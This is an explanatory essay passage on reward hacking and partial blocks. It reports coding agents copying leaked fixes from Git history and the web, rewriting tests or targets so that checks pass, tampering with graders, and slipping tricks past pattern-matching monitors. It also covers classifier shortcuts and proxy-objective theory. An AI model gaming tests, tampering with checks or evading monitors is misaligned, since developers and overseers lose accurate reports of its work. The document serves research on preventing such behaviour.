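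Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of this but drew a different conclusion. He thought a system that maximises an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties would be unworkable for many reasons, and that reasonable researchers would mostly explore other designs. On this view, the argument is a reason to abandon the approach, and researchers working on better designs needn't treat it as a separate problem. The argument's author doubted that other designs would avoid the problem. He expected that an agent designed to do what its overseer would approve of, for example, would also turn out to maximise over a rich set of options once someone worked out the details.

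Developers have since trained coding agents in much the way Christiano thought unlikely. They reward an agent for passing tests and add penalties for the tricks they have noticed. The resulting agent may not explicitly maximise anything, but the training process does, so the argument applies to that process.

The pattern is older than these systems. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to help design a fleet for Traveller, a space-combat game, and won the American championship with it. The fleet had a large number of nearly immobile ships with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules extensively, but Lenat won again in 1982 because Eurisko found that the rules let players destroy their own damaged ships, which made much the same strategy work. The organisers then said they would abolish the tournament if Eurisko won again, and Lenat stopped entering.

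### Leaked answers in coding environments

Developers often build training tasks for coding agents from real software projects in which somebody fixed a bug. They restore the version from before the fix, describe the bug and ask the agent to repair it. The agent earns a reward if the repaired program passes hidden tests. The developers want it to earn the reward by understanding the code, but it can also do so by finding and copying the published fix.

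The fix is usually stored in more than one place in the environment. Most projects use Git, a version-control system that keeps a snapshot of every saved version, with labels pointing to some of the snapshots. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), going back to an earlier version or deleting a label leaves the later snapshots in storage until a clean-up removes them. A developer can therefore restore the old version, see no trace of the fix in the project's files, and still give the agent a copy of the fix.

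In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. On bug-fixing tasks, the models retrieved fixes from the version history. In CodeWorld, the task was to write a missing feature. The models instead recovered it from leftover build files, installed copies, package archives and parallel source directories, so deleting any one of these sources would have left the others available.

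In one early run, 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts used a leaked solution, as did 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that using a leaked solution made an attempt about five times as likely to earn a reward. CodeWorld's tasks were also hard, so training had few honest successes to reinforce. When the researchers screened the tasks with another model, it failed all eight attempts on 83% of them.

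Zhang and colleagues removed the version history that exposed fixes, the build files, the installed copies and the parallel directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before grading, so an agent could not improve its score by editing them.

### Successive fixes to SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, had a similar leak. In 2025 users reported that agents were reading later versions of the projects they were supposed to repair. The maintainers removed the later history and did more clean-up in early 2026. According to Gui, people afterwards documented the same exploit in several other benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder one. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that public copies of SWE-Bench Pro could contain later history even with internet access switched off. It tested four models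 with and without explicit instructions about using Git, and all four scored higher with them.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how often agents took these routes. An automated auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the version history in 9%. Of its successes, 63% came from retrieving the fix.

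Jain then closed both routes by removing the version history until scoring time and blocking almost all internet access. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than its use of leaked fixes would suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87.1 points. If its other successes were unaffected, it must have solved about three quarters of the problems behind those 55 points again with both routes closed. The agent had mostly been copying answers it could have worked out, and after the block it solved those problems as the designers intended. It could not solve the rest without a retrieved fix.

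Jain closed both routes together, so the result doesn't show what would have happened after closing only one. Agents also picked up clues that nobody had thought of as leaks. In one task, the installed copy of a program dated from after the bug fix. An agent ran it, failed to reproduce the bug and inferred that a fix already existed, which pushed it towards looking for one.

### After the known leaks are closed

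The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, examined what its agents did after it had removed later history and disabled internet access for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compares how often attempts passed the tests when they involved different tricks:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
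| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix externally | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents still searched the version history in a fifth of attempts, though those attempts did slightly worse than average. The behaviours that went with higher pass rates were the ones that cleaning the environment hadn't stopped. The table doesn't show how much any trick helped, because agents may turn to tricks when stuck on a hard problem, which would make the tricks look less useful than they are.

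To deal with the remaining routes, the Qwen Team added a monitor that checked the whole record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and reduced the reward if it found a match. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through new attempts, and the team added any recurring trick to the list. On average across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

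The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, while the share that looked honest grew by half. That is a large improvement by the team's measure, but the measure came from the same monitor that set the penalties. If training had taught the agent a trick that the monitor didn't recognise, passes obtained with that trick would have counted as honest. The iterative updates reduce this risk but don't remove it.

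Other developers have built similar defences. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes an audit of agents running without restrictions, after which the developers removed stored future versions and began scanning complete records for attempts to find the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports isolating the network and then using an agent to search for remaining exploits until it found none. The AI company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gave zero reward to solutions that a judge identified as hacks. When new hacks appeared during training, it also removed the tasks that allowed them. Removing a task eliminates every hack it allows, including undiscovered ones, but the removals shrank the pool of tasks over time.

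### Whether agents keep looking

Closing a leak removes the benefit of searching for it, but an agent that has already learned to search may continue. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, with three attempts each. The agents could read files but not change them, and had no internet access or future versions to find. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. They typically began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they looked for later versions, then searched Git's internal storage, and then the rest of the machine.

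Attempts were rare on easy tasks. No model made one when asked to correct a malformed email address or add a missing label for an image format, which were among the easiest tasks by Gui's measure. This fits how penalties work, since no harmful plan scores higher when the honest route already earns the reward.

Gui thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. *SWE-Master* (2026) offers some support for this. Its developers intercepted attempts to retrieve solutions and returned a warning, both while the model learned from examples and during reinforcement learning. When they later lifted the restriction, the model performed slightly worse, which they attribute to its never having learned to use the shortcut well. Blocking a shortcut from the start of training may therefore prevent a habit that a later block would have to overcome.

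Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's experiment. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting installed packages, which was a reasonable way to fix a build failure. Gui concludes that earlier problems with Claude models have been resolved. Jain's audit makes that conclusion doubtful, because the same model, at maximum effort and with web access, retrieved the fix in most of its successes. Good behaviour in a sealed environment is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in an open one. The two studies also differed in their instructions, tasks and tools, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts.

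Removing files also can't stop a model from recalling an answer it saw in training. In one of Gui's examples, a model remembered the published code and tried to download it to check. Gui counts recall alone as honest work, but *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) lists training memory as a shortcut, alongside version history and published code. The same study found that telling agents to construct original solutions drastically reduced shortcuts and had little effect on their ability to solve problems, though it warns that instructions can't replace a sealed environment.

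### Correcting one bias in a reward model

Chatbot developers face a related problem when they train on human preferences. They first train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model learns features that tend to accompany good ratings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, flattery and formatting among these features, and points out that they are easier to produce than better reasoning. If a developer corrects the reward model's bias towards long answers, the chatbot might use more headings and bullet points instead.

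The survey calls ad hoc patches insufficient. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *IR³* that length penalties address wordiness but miss other kinds of gaming. Both objections give reason to expect that formatting will remain a problem after a length correction, but they don't establish that the correction makes formatting worse, which would require the optimizer to substitute formatting for length.

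A small calculation shows when substitution would occur. Suppose the reward model adds 0.4 points for each unit of extra length, L, and 0.3 for each unit of extra formatting, F. Training also limits how far the chatbot can drift from its original style, with drift measured as L² + F². The limit could be a fixed budget, say a total drift of at most 100, or a fixed price, say 0.025 points per unit of drift. Both lead to the same starting point, but they differ once the developer removes the bonus for length:

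| | Extra length | Extra formatting | Undeserved points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 8 | 6 | 5.0 |
| After it, with a fixed budget | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| After it, with a fixed price | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |

If total drift is capped, length and formatting compete for it, so removing one leaves room for more of the other. The usual training objective, which both papers write out, instead applies a fixed penalty to each unit of drift. In this simple model, the amount of formatting then doesn't depend on length, so correcting length would leave the formatting problem unchanged. If a developer responded to the lower scores by reducing the penalty, formatting would increase and substitution would return.

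To find out which is happening, a developer can train two chatbots from the same starting point, one with the length correction and one without, and compare their formatting. Examining only the corrected chatbot would prove little, because any heavy formatting might have been there before.

Beigi and colleagues try to correct several biases together. They reconstruct what a trained chatbot seems to be optimising for, break it down into interpretable features, and find those that are unusually active in answers known to be hacks. Training can then ignore or penalise these features. The method identified hacking features with over 90% precision and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. But it needs examples of each kind of hack, so, like simpler patches, it only addresses hacks that people have already caught.

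The Qwen Team removed a preference for length without penalising length, by changing what the judge evaluated. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code. The team replaced it with a judge that tested the pages by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms in a live browser. Output length stayed stable and test scores rose. Extra code doesn't help a button work, so the new judge rewarded it much less.

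### A case where a penalty worked

The best evidence for penalties comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which uses an environment designed to make hacking easy to measure. Models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. They could edit two files, one containing the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other containing the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed, while the researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle. A hack was any response that passed the test without solving the puzzle.

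Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. Only two of eight models learned to hack without this training. Some models hacked much more often after it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in over 96% of cases.

The hacks took two forms. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed. A smaller model, which had learned to hack without seeing the examples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. A penalty only for editing the test would have covered all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks but none of the smaller model's.

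Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from hacking. One was a flat penalty *p*, which reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − *p*. Another was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards.

| Measure | Hacking | Performance on the real puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
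| Mild instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the instruction was removed | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Removing hacks from the examples | Near zero | About 78% |

Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, probably because they make hacking the better choice on fewer puzzles. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it earns *s* on average. A hack earns 1 − *p*, where *p* is the penalty, so hacking is better whenever *s* is less than 1 − *p*. That covers puzzles the model solves less than 75% of the time when the penalty is 0.25, but only those it solves less than 25% of the time when the penalty is 0.75. All three penalties leave an incentive to hack puzzles the model can't solve at all, because even a penalised hack earns something and an honest failure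 earns nothing.

Instructions produced poor results here, but a similar instruction did little harm in *Shortcutting the Fix*. Khalifa and colleagues were training a small model that had already learned to hack, so its reward collapsed when it stopped hacking. *Shortcutting the Fix* tested fully trained agents that could already do much of the work honestly.

The penalty also reduced some hacking it didn't cover. The researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the typical hack was to write the visible tests' expected answers directly into the program. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI judge found such hacks in 38% when the model had trained without a penalty and 15% when it had trained with the strongest penalty. On a harder set of problems, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. This is evidence against automatic substitution, since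 punishing one kind of cheating made another kind less common. But the model had hacked only 3% of the time on HumanEval before any of this training, so the penalty didn't prevent all of the increase.

### Why the penalty held

Countdown-Code lacks two of the conditions that the nearest unblocked strategy depends on. The researchers could specify the real goal exactly, because anyone can check whether an expression equals a number. The domain was also small, with two files and one place to write the answer, so a hack always involved changing something the model had no reason to touch. Comparing the files with the originals would therefore catch every hack, including ones nobody had predicted, whether the model changed the test or the target.

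A file comparison can't catch an agent copying a leaked solution, because the agent only has to read it, which leaves the files unchanged. Reading the version history is also often legitimate. Gui counts routine browsing of a project's full history as honest work, even when it reveals later versions, and counts it as hacking only when the agent is looking for the fix. Detecting this kind of hacking therefore requires judging what the agent was trying to do from a record that may contain hundreds of commands, so the Qwen Team's list of suspicious patterns could never be complete in the way a file comparison is.

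Filtering the examples worked because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not discovered the hacks when it trained without examples, so removing the demonstrations removed its only way of finding them. The same filter would not have protected the two models that learned to hack without demonstrations. Filtering also requires someone to check each example against the real goal. Khalifa and colleagues could do that easily and had to do it only once, but a developer with thousands of examples of software repairs would have to decide for each one whether the agent worked out the fix or found it.

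The hacks in Countdown-Code were also simple and happened in a single response. Khalifa and colleagues say the environment doesn't capture concealed hacks spread over a long series of actions, which are harder to detect and are possible where coding agents work.

Detecting every instance of a behaviour may still not prevent it if the penalty is too weak. In Maco-RL's training, an AI judge helped set the reward for office tasks. The judge was too lenient about malformed commands, which the system couldn't carry out. One attempt earned the full reward although the system had rejected commands 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected commands, and training collapsed.

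Malformed commands are easy to detect because the program that reads them rejects them automatically. Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier version of the model and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each error, without letting the reward fall below zero. Once an attempt contained ten errors, further errors did not reduce its reward. Performance deteriorated again at step 146. They went back once more, cut the number of turns from 150 to 50 and halved the length of responses, but training collapsed at step 187. Finally, they ended each attempt at its first malformed command and gave that attempt no reward. Training then remained stable until at least step 270.

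## How much coverage is enough when some routes stay open

Most blocks leave some routes open, because the designer doesn't know about them or can't practically close them. *Coverage* is the share of usable proxies or routes that a block reaches. Partial coverage can be enough for a system that classifies fixed data, as long as the block reaches the strongest proxies. It gives much weaker protection against an agent that acts on the world, because the agent can change the variables that the designer left out.

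### A benchmark with two shortcuts

The clearest evidence on partial blocks comes from image classifiers that rely on *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in training but may stop predicting it later. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. The background of a bird photograph is a shortcut if the task is to recognise birds by their appearance, but not if it is to sort them by habitat.

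In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study how classifiers behave when two shortcuts are available. The classifier must label each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both were mismatched in only one image in 400. They then measured how many percentage points accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both didn't match the car.

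| Training method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Resampling by background | 92.6% | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Resampling by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| A method using labels for both cues (DI) | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | None |
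| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Resampling the training data to break the link with the background solved that problem but more than tripled the drop for images with a misleading object. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. But the resampling also roughly halved the drop in the worst case, when both the background and the object were misleading.

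The second row also suggests why the object became more harmful. The drops of 36.4 and 35.8 are almost equal, so it hardly mattered whether the background matched the car. The classifier had stopped using the background, which used to help it when the object was misleading. Losing that help would increase errors even if the classifier gave the object no more weight than before.

Methods that infer shortcut labels had the same problem. EIIL, for example, infers them from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. After one pass through the training data, that model relied mostly on the background, so EIIL corrected for the background, and the drop for misleading objects grew to 24.7 points. After two passes, the model relied more on the object, so EIIL corrected for the object, and the drop for misleading backgrounds grew to 21.5 points.

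Li and colleagues designed the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut and combines the layers according to the kind of change it detects in an image. It avoids the problem on UrbanCars, but the designer has to know which kinds of shortcut exist. The researchers also found a previously unreported shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images cut a common network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network began labeling other images as cartons.

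### The margin rule

*MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing several shortcuts at once, described the interaction between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi has since worked it out for the simplified linear classifier introduced earlier, which adds up the log-odds of its cues. Each image has several shortcuts and a *core* cue, which the designer wants the classifier to use. A cue's *salience* is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The cues are independent given the correct answer.

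To cover a shortcut, the developer edits the training images so that the cue becomes random while the label stays correct, for example by swapping in random backgrounds. Training on the edited images gives the covered cue a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. For an image whose core cue is right, the classifier's *margin* is then

core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that mislead.

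The classifier is right if the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise.

Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. The bird's shape, the core cue, predicts the class correctly 90% of the time, which gives it a salience of 2.197. The three shortcuts are the background, which is correct 95% of the time (salience 2.944), a watermark (80%, 1.386) and a colour tint (70%, 0.847). The table gives the margin for every combination of misleading shortcuts.

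| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | Background covered | Background and watermark covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.374 | 4.430 | 3.044 |
| Background | 1.486 | 4.430 | 3.044 |
| Watermark | 4.602 | 1.658 | 3.044 |
| Tint | 5.680 | 2.736 | 1.350 |
| Background and watermark | −1.286 | 1.658 | 3.044 |
| Background and tint | −0.208 | 2.736 | 1.350 |
| Watermark and tint | 2.908 | −0.036 | 1.350 |
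| All three | −2.980 | −0.036 | 1.350 |

Covering the background raises the worst margin from −2.980 to −0.036, just short of a correct answer. It also makes the answer wrong for the group in which the watermark and tint are misleading, because the background had previously outweighed them. Covering the watermark as well makes the answer correct for every group, even though the tint is still open.

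Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse. In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut misleads and so reduces the margin, and covering one removes that reduction. In a group where the same shortcut points to the right answer, covering it lowers the margin instead. Predictions for that group change from right to wrong exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

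Coverage is sufficient when the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the shortcuts still open. Covering the most salient shortcuts first therefore gives the smallest sufficient block. The number of shortcuts covered is a poor guide to whether coverage is sufficient. With two of the three shortcuts covered, every group is fixed if those two are the background and watermark, but the worst margin remains negative (2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747) if they are the watermark and tint.

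A partial block can do more harm than good on ordinary data. Among training-like images whose shape is right, covering only the background corrects the predictions for two groups that make up 1.9% of images but makes them wrong for a group that makes up 5.7%. Overall accuracy on ordinary data falls from 97% to about 90%, and covering the watermark too leaves it at 90%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the shape is wrong in a tenth of images and the shortcuts often corrected the error. The block is worthwhile only if the designer expects the shortcuts to become unreliable or cares about the people in the rare groups.

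### Faulty edits

Developers increasingly use generative models to edit images and another model to check that the relevant content is unchanged. The checker will sometimes accept a faulty edit, such as one that replaces a bird along with the background but keeps the old label. Such edits make the bird's shape look like a less reliable predictor of the label than it is.

If a share δ of the edits has this fault, the core cue is right in the edited data with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. Let q be the reliability of a single cue whose salience equals the total of the uncovered shortcuts. The classifier then gets every group right only if δ is below

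(p − q)/(2p − 1).

When only the tint is uncovered, q is 0.7 and the tolerance is (0.9 − 0.7)/0.8 = 25%. At that rate, the shape and the tint would each be right in 70% of the edited images. Covering the background and tint but not the watermark would lower the tolerance to 12.5%, and covering all three would raise it to 50%.

The tolerance can vanish if the training data contain no noise and the developer trains the classifier until it fits every example. Suppose the tint matched the label in every training image. One faulty edit would make the shape contradict a label while the tint still matched them all, so the classifier could fit every example by relying on the tint alone. In a simulation by Alavi, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. Limiting the size of the weights restored some tolerance. In theory, a single genuine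 image in which the uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label is enough to make the classifier use the core cue again.

### Tests on deep networks

Alavi used several image tasks to test whether the predictions for linear classifiers also hold for deep networks. In one task, networks had to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. A network with ordinary training was 99.2% accurate on data like its training data but 0% accurate in its worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, about as high as the weak core cue allowed.

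The network's margin in the worst group rose every time the experiment covered one more shortcut. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. When a newly covered shortcut had been helping and an uncovered one was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. The theory wrongly predicted that further coverage would not affect groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already; their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The prediction assumed a correct core cue, but the network often misread the animal and relied on the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer.

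Another experiment added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average in groups where only uncovered shortcuts misled the network, and no group improved significantly. Training the network to ignore some shortcuts therefore didn't teach it to ignore shortcuts in general.

Having eight shortcuts also made them harder to find. Changing one at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported it, so a test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight. In the linear model, this measurement also ranks shortcuts by salience, so a developer can use it to choose which one to cover next.

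For a more realistic test, Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. Covering only the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

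The predictions about faulty edits were less accurate. On the cats and dogs, accuracy in the worst group declined gradually as faults increased, with no sharp threshold. On the birds, the predicted tolerances were 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but a 5% fault rate cut the first network's worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then accounted for one class making up only 21% of the images, which lowered the predicted tolerances to 3% and 21%. These fit the results, but the correction was derived after the original predictions failed, so it needs testing on new data.

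How much a block covers also depends on the quality of the edits. On UrbanCars, exact edits raised accuracy in the worst group from 20% to 94%, while edits from a generative model raised it to 72%. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but on the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. A developer who counted the background as blocked would have overestimated the coverage. The same work presents a certificate for trained models that includes an audit of the edits.

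### Regularisation and unknown concepts

Editing requires the developer to identify each shortcut. *Regularisation*, which adds a penalty on the model's weights to its training error, seems not to require this. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed it in linear models with three kinds of input. Known concepts are expert-labelled causes of the outcome, such as a bird's beak. Unknown concepts are unlabelled causes. The rest are shortcuts. A pre-trained network extracts the unknown concepts and the shortcuts together, so the developer can't tell them apart.

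An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours models that use few variables. If a shortcut correlates perfectly with an unknown concept, the model can predict equally well with either, and it may keep the shortcut and drop the real cause. EYE, a penalty designed to favour known concepts, can also increase reliance on shortcuts.

An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, can increase a shortcut's weight. Hong and colleagues conclude that it never does, though they also conclude that it suppresses unknown causes. Suppose the outcome equals an unknown concept U, a shortcut S has a correlation of 0.9 with U, and both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on U and 0 on S. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.5, they are about 0.48 and 0.31. The penalty moves weight onto the shortcut because splitting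 weight between two similar variables makes the sum of squares smaller.

Other penalties are smaller for variables that seem to cause the outcome. They work only if the estimates of causal effects are accurate, so they still depend on identifying the shortcuts.

Eliminating every shortcut may not be a sensible goal. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, prove that any classifier that makes some mistakes has a shortcut relative to the core feature. Their definition of a feature includes the classifier's own prediction, so the theorem doesn't imply that there is always a recognisable cue to remove.

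### Agents that can change what the objective omits

A classifier can't alter the photographs it receives, so if it relies on a watermark, the harm depends on how often the watermark leads to a wrong classification. An agent that acts on the world can change the variables its objective leaves out, and may keep changing them as long as this raises its score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by several attributes. The designer prefers more of every attribute, and each has a minimum. The attributes all draw on limited resources, so once these are fully used, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent maximizes an objective that includes some of the attributes and omits at least one.

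"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its proxy objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy rewards. This happens even if the agent has no preference about the omitted attribute.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the recommender starts with high diversity and well-being, draws on both equally, and can't push any attribute below zero:

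| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, because revenue and quality start out low. The true value peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting point, while the objective rises throughout. A designer who tested the recommender only during the first stage would see both numbers improve.

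The loss here is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. A second theorem covers attributes with much lower minimums. It requires that, for any level of true value, the achievable states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs can both produce this condition. When it holds, true value can end up below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designer omits and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

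Protecting one omitted attribute makes the optimizer cut the others more. Suppose all four attributes are at 5 and the designer fixes well-being there. To raise revenue and quality to 6 each, the recommender has to cut diversity to 1.73, instead of cutting diversity and well-being to 3.74 each. The block lowers the true value from 19.48 to 18.73. If the recommender optimizes fully, however, the block raises the final true value from 14.14 to 17.25. Whether a partial block helps therefore depends on how far the agent will optimize.

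Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when the designer can't list the omitted attributes. The second is to keep updating the objective to count whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. In the example, the designer would reward revenue and quality at the start and stop when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't lower an omitted attribute without using the freed resources, and leaves people able to change its objective.

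### Why safe proxies are so rare

A designer might hope to choose an objective that is incomplete but never leads the agent astray. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. More precisely, the proxy and the true reward must never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may rate them equal where the other doesn't.

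Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. As Skalse and colleagues explain, leaving out details is safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. The margin rule similarly requires the core cue to outweigh all the open shortcuts combined.

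This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so one time in ten, has a proxy score and a true score of 0.1. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen is better, with a true score of 1, but it ranks lower on the proxy because its proxy score is 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent can choose from all randomised policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or rate them all equal. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. If every small variation is available, two sums with different weights will rank some pair of policies differently. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because small variations are still available.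 But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that harm will occur. A proxy counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about a policy that no agent would find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

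### Proxies that hold near familiar behaviour

Later work sets a weaker requirement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy produces. They define hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields a lower true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that its corrected proxies meet it.

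In one simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when the cars drive as people do. But when the cars were optimized for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation did not reflect it.

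Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty for leaving the base policy's familiar situations. Chatbot developers already penalise changes in the model's choice of actions, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. The new penalty therefore applies to how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better:

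| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in all three cases. But these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real designer couldn't measure. The penalty also achieved less than half of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation.

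Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the stated correlation with the proxy. In their experiments this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. If r is the correlation and g is the rise in the proxy, the true reward must rise by at least

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

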